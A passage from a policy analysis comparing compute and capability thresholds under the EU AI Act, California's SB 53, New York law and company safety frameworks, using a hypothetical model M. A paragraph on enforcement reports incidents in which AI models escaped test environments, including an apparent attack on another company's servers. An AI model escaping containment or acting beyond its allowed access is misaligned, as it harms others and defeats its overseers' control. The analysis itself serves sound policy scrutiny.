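Part of the difficulty may be that the Act gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. But the Act also compares models with the most advanced ones, and because the compute used for those keeps growing, this is a reason to raise it. To set a number, the Commission has to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models.

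California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules, though the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. The 2023 order was the most flexible, because the Secretary of Commerce could replace its figures at any time, but it was also the easiest to abolish, and a new president revoked it on his first day.

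### A cheap filter, then evaluation

California's expert group and the Frontier Model Forum both favour using compute to select models and then testing those models for dangerous capabilities. Transformer spells out the important condition that any restrictions must depend on the test results, never on compute alone.

Transformer would also raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models turned out to be harmless. This is reasonable for spotting an ability that no model has shown before, but it gives no protection once models trained with less compute acquire that ability, a problem that Transformer explicitly sets aside.

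The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks it finds. The Act doesn't set a capability level at which a developer has to stop, so its effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges each developer's measures.

SB 53 adds a revenue test as a second filter between the two stages. A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The legislature therefore set the compute threshold but let companies choose their own capability thresholds.

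### One model under two laws

Model M from the first section used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Suppose its developer earns $300 million a year and wants to publish the weights in both places.

In the EU, the developer knows from its training plan that M will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of settling the plan. If it had planned a smaller run and extended it halfway through, the two weeks would start with the decision to extend. It files the notification through EU SEND, the platform specified on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The lighter rules for open-source models exempt a developer from some transparency duties only if the model poses no systemic risk, so they don't help this developer.

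The developer might contest the classification by arguing that M is far from the frontier, for example if M scores 145 on Epoch AI's index when the best model scores 173. This argument would be misleading because the danger comes from one specific ability, which a general score may not show. The Commission would need to ask for biological test results before accepting it. If the rebuttal fails, the developer must evaluate M, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It would probably struggle to justify publishing the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

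If it published them anyway, the Commission could intervene. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer 3% would be $9 million, so the fine could be up to €15 million.

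California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't apply to M. M was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the law's threshold, and the law doesn't let the state designate models individually. The developer could therefore publish M's weights without telling the state what M can do.

Suppose the developer then uses another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and M becomes a frontier model. The developer must publish a short report when it releases M, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, whereas New York allows 72 hours.

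With revenue of $300 million, though, the developer doesn't count as large, so SB 53 still doesn't require it to assess catastrophic risk. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028, because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Starting in 2028, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

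The outcome in California is hard to defend for a model this dangerous. The revenue test spares small companies a burden, but M's hazard doesn't depend on who owns it. A better rule would require even small frontier developers to run a few basic tests for the most serious dangers, and require the paperwork only from large developers.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Leading developers base safety decisions mostly on capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. A model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could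 find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI thus released a model it had rated Critical, but used the threshold to decide who could use which abilities.

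This decision came about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity. An annual review of a legal threshold could easily miss a change that fast. OpenAI also did not need to know whether compute, data or reasoning training had produced the ability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capabilities. The company's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows how much judgement this can involve. Anthropic found that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the end of the month. Outsiders can't determine from a general ranking like this whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold,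 so they have to rely largely on the company's own assessment.

Companies can also change their policies. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The change may have been sensible, since one company's pause does little if others continue. But a regulator can't treat a company threshold as a fixed limit if the company can move it when it becomes burdensome.

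State law now makes these policies partly binding. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that New York will require large developers to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, as California already does. A developer can still revise its framework, but in California it has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. Ignoring a threshold is therefore riskier for a developer than publicly weakening it.

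### Who measures and who checks

Under all these rules, the developer is the first to count its compute, run its own tests and decide whether it has crossed a threshold. The rules differ in who can check its conclusion.

The EU has the strongest powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request technical documents, run evaluations and demand corrective steps. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that developers of the most capable models must also use outside experts for testing.

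The AI Office's capacity to review models is more doubtful. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each review took 2.5 person-years, the invented figure used earlier, and the staff did nothing else, they could complete about 14 reviews a year. That is less than half the number of new models forecast to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

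In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents where their models had escaped test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the Commission believed that developers didn't always know what their agents were doing. If the Commission can miss an attack on another company's servers, it could more easily miss an incorrect compute total.

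*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results. Compute use should be easier to verify, because checking an evaluation means repeating it with the same access and often the same specialists.

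California relies more on public disclosure. Its Attorney General can sue a large developer that misstates its risks or breaks its own framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't set up a state body to test models. New York's Department of Financial Services has wider powers to make and enforce rules, but will need to develop the technical skill to use them.

### Staying under each line

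A developer can avoid most of these thresholds without breaking the law.

| Line | How to stay under it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | Distil a stronger model, or use computation that the Commission doesn't count | The Commission can designate the model |
| EU, one-third rule for people who modify a model | Spread further training over several companies | The rule is only indicative, and the original developer keeps its duties |
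| EU, rebuttal | Submit weak benchmark results | The Commission can run its own evaluation |
| California, New York and Illinois, 10²⁶ FLOP | Stop just short, or distil | No power to designate models |
| California and New York, $500 million revenue | Train the model before earning much, or spin off an independent company | Affiliates' revenue counts |
| Company capability threshold | Choose easier tests, or rewrite the policy | Publication, outside testers and, for large developers, state law |

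A developer may be able to get below a compute threshold just by waiting. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as M would require less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about seven months, and a model that now requires 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the state thresholds in about three weeks. With delays this short, a developer might fall below a threshold without trying to.

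The one-third rule for modifying a model leaves a different gap. For M, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. If three unrelated companies trained M further in turn, each using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would add 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, almost as much as the original run, but none of them would pass the limit. However, Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the limit as only indicative.

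SB 53 may have the opposite problem. Its compute total includes both the original training run and any changes a developer makes to an earlier model. Read literally, the law could classify a small firm as a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning an open model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's rule avoids this by ignoring small modifications.

Keeping a model in-house may not exempt a company from regulation. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that are never released publicly. SB 53 applies to developers once they start training a frontier model, and it requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

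Concealment seems less likely. Critics have suggested that developers could hide a large run by spreading it over many locations. Transformer replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie about it to a government that could well find out. This argument is persuasive for established companies with many employees and cloud contracts. The legal routes in the table are a bigger worry, because developers can use them without hiding anything.

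### Whether to replace compute in the law

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and compute or on a model's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets its thresholds by compute and revenue.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to replace the compute definition. Under her proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult industry to develop a new definition based on the capabilities relevant to each danger, and would update it regularly. She argues that 10²⁶ FLOP never had a strong technical basis and that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. In her view, developers of harmless models will then pay for unnecessary audits and reports, while equally capable models trained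 with less compute will not be covered.

Transformer would keep training compute as the first filter. It argues that without one, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, even though most models obviously have none, and that this would be ruinous for start-ups. Transformer accepts that models like o1 weaken the link between training compute and capability, and suggests adding further triggers, such as one for models that match the capabilities of those above the compute threshold.

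Maldonado's complaint about excessive burdens is fairly weak for California, where a small frontier developer has to do little beyond filing a short report and incident notices. It is stronger in the EU, where the duties to evaluate and secure a model apply whatever the developer's revenue. The rebuttal is supposed to free developers of harmless models from these duties, but preparing one also costs money.

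Maldonado's point about models that escape the threshold is harder to answer. The EU can at least designate such models, but the state laws have no equivalent, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models to match California. Maldonado also worries that legal definitions will drift apart. In the United States they have recently become more alike, which makes compliance easier but leaves every state with the same gap.

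Transformer's warning about testing every model is overstated, because a capability rule could start with cheap benchmarks that start-ups could afford. The method that Hobbhahn and colleagues designed for the EU does this, and ends the process if a model scores low on one general test. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains how the Commission should set thresholds, would also allow this approach. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, both thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. Compute alone hardly meets that standard for reasoning models.

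The EU's duty to notify can begin before training, and security has to be in place during training, so these duties need an indicator that developers can calculate from a training plan. Most of SB 53's duties begin at release, when capability scores exist. For those duties, defining the covered models by capability could work, provided that someone other than the developer checked results close to the threshold.

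The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think that discrimination and similar harms belong in other laws, and Transformer's extra trigger for models of similar capability would do much of what Maldonado wants. The states could add such a trigger, or copy the EU's power to designate individual models, while keeping 10²⁶ FLOP as the first filter. With either change, California could have acted on M as soon as somebody showed what it could do, even though its training compute was only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
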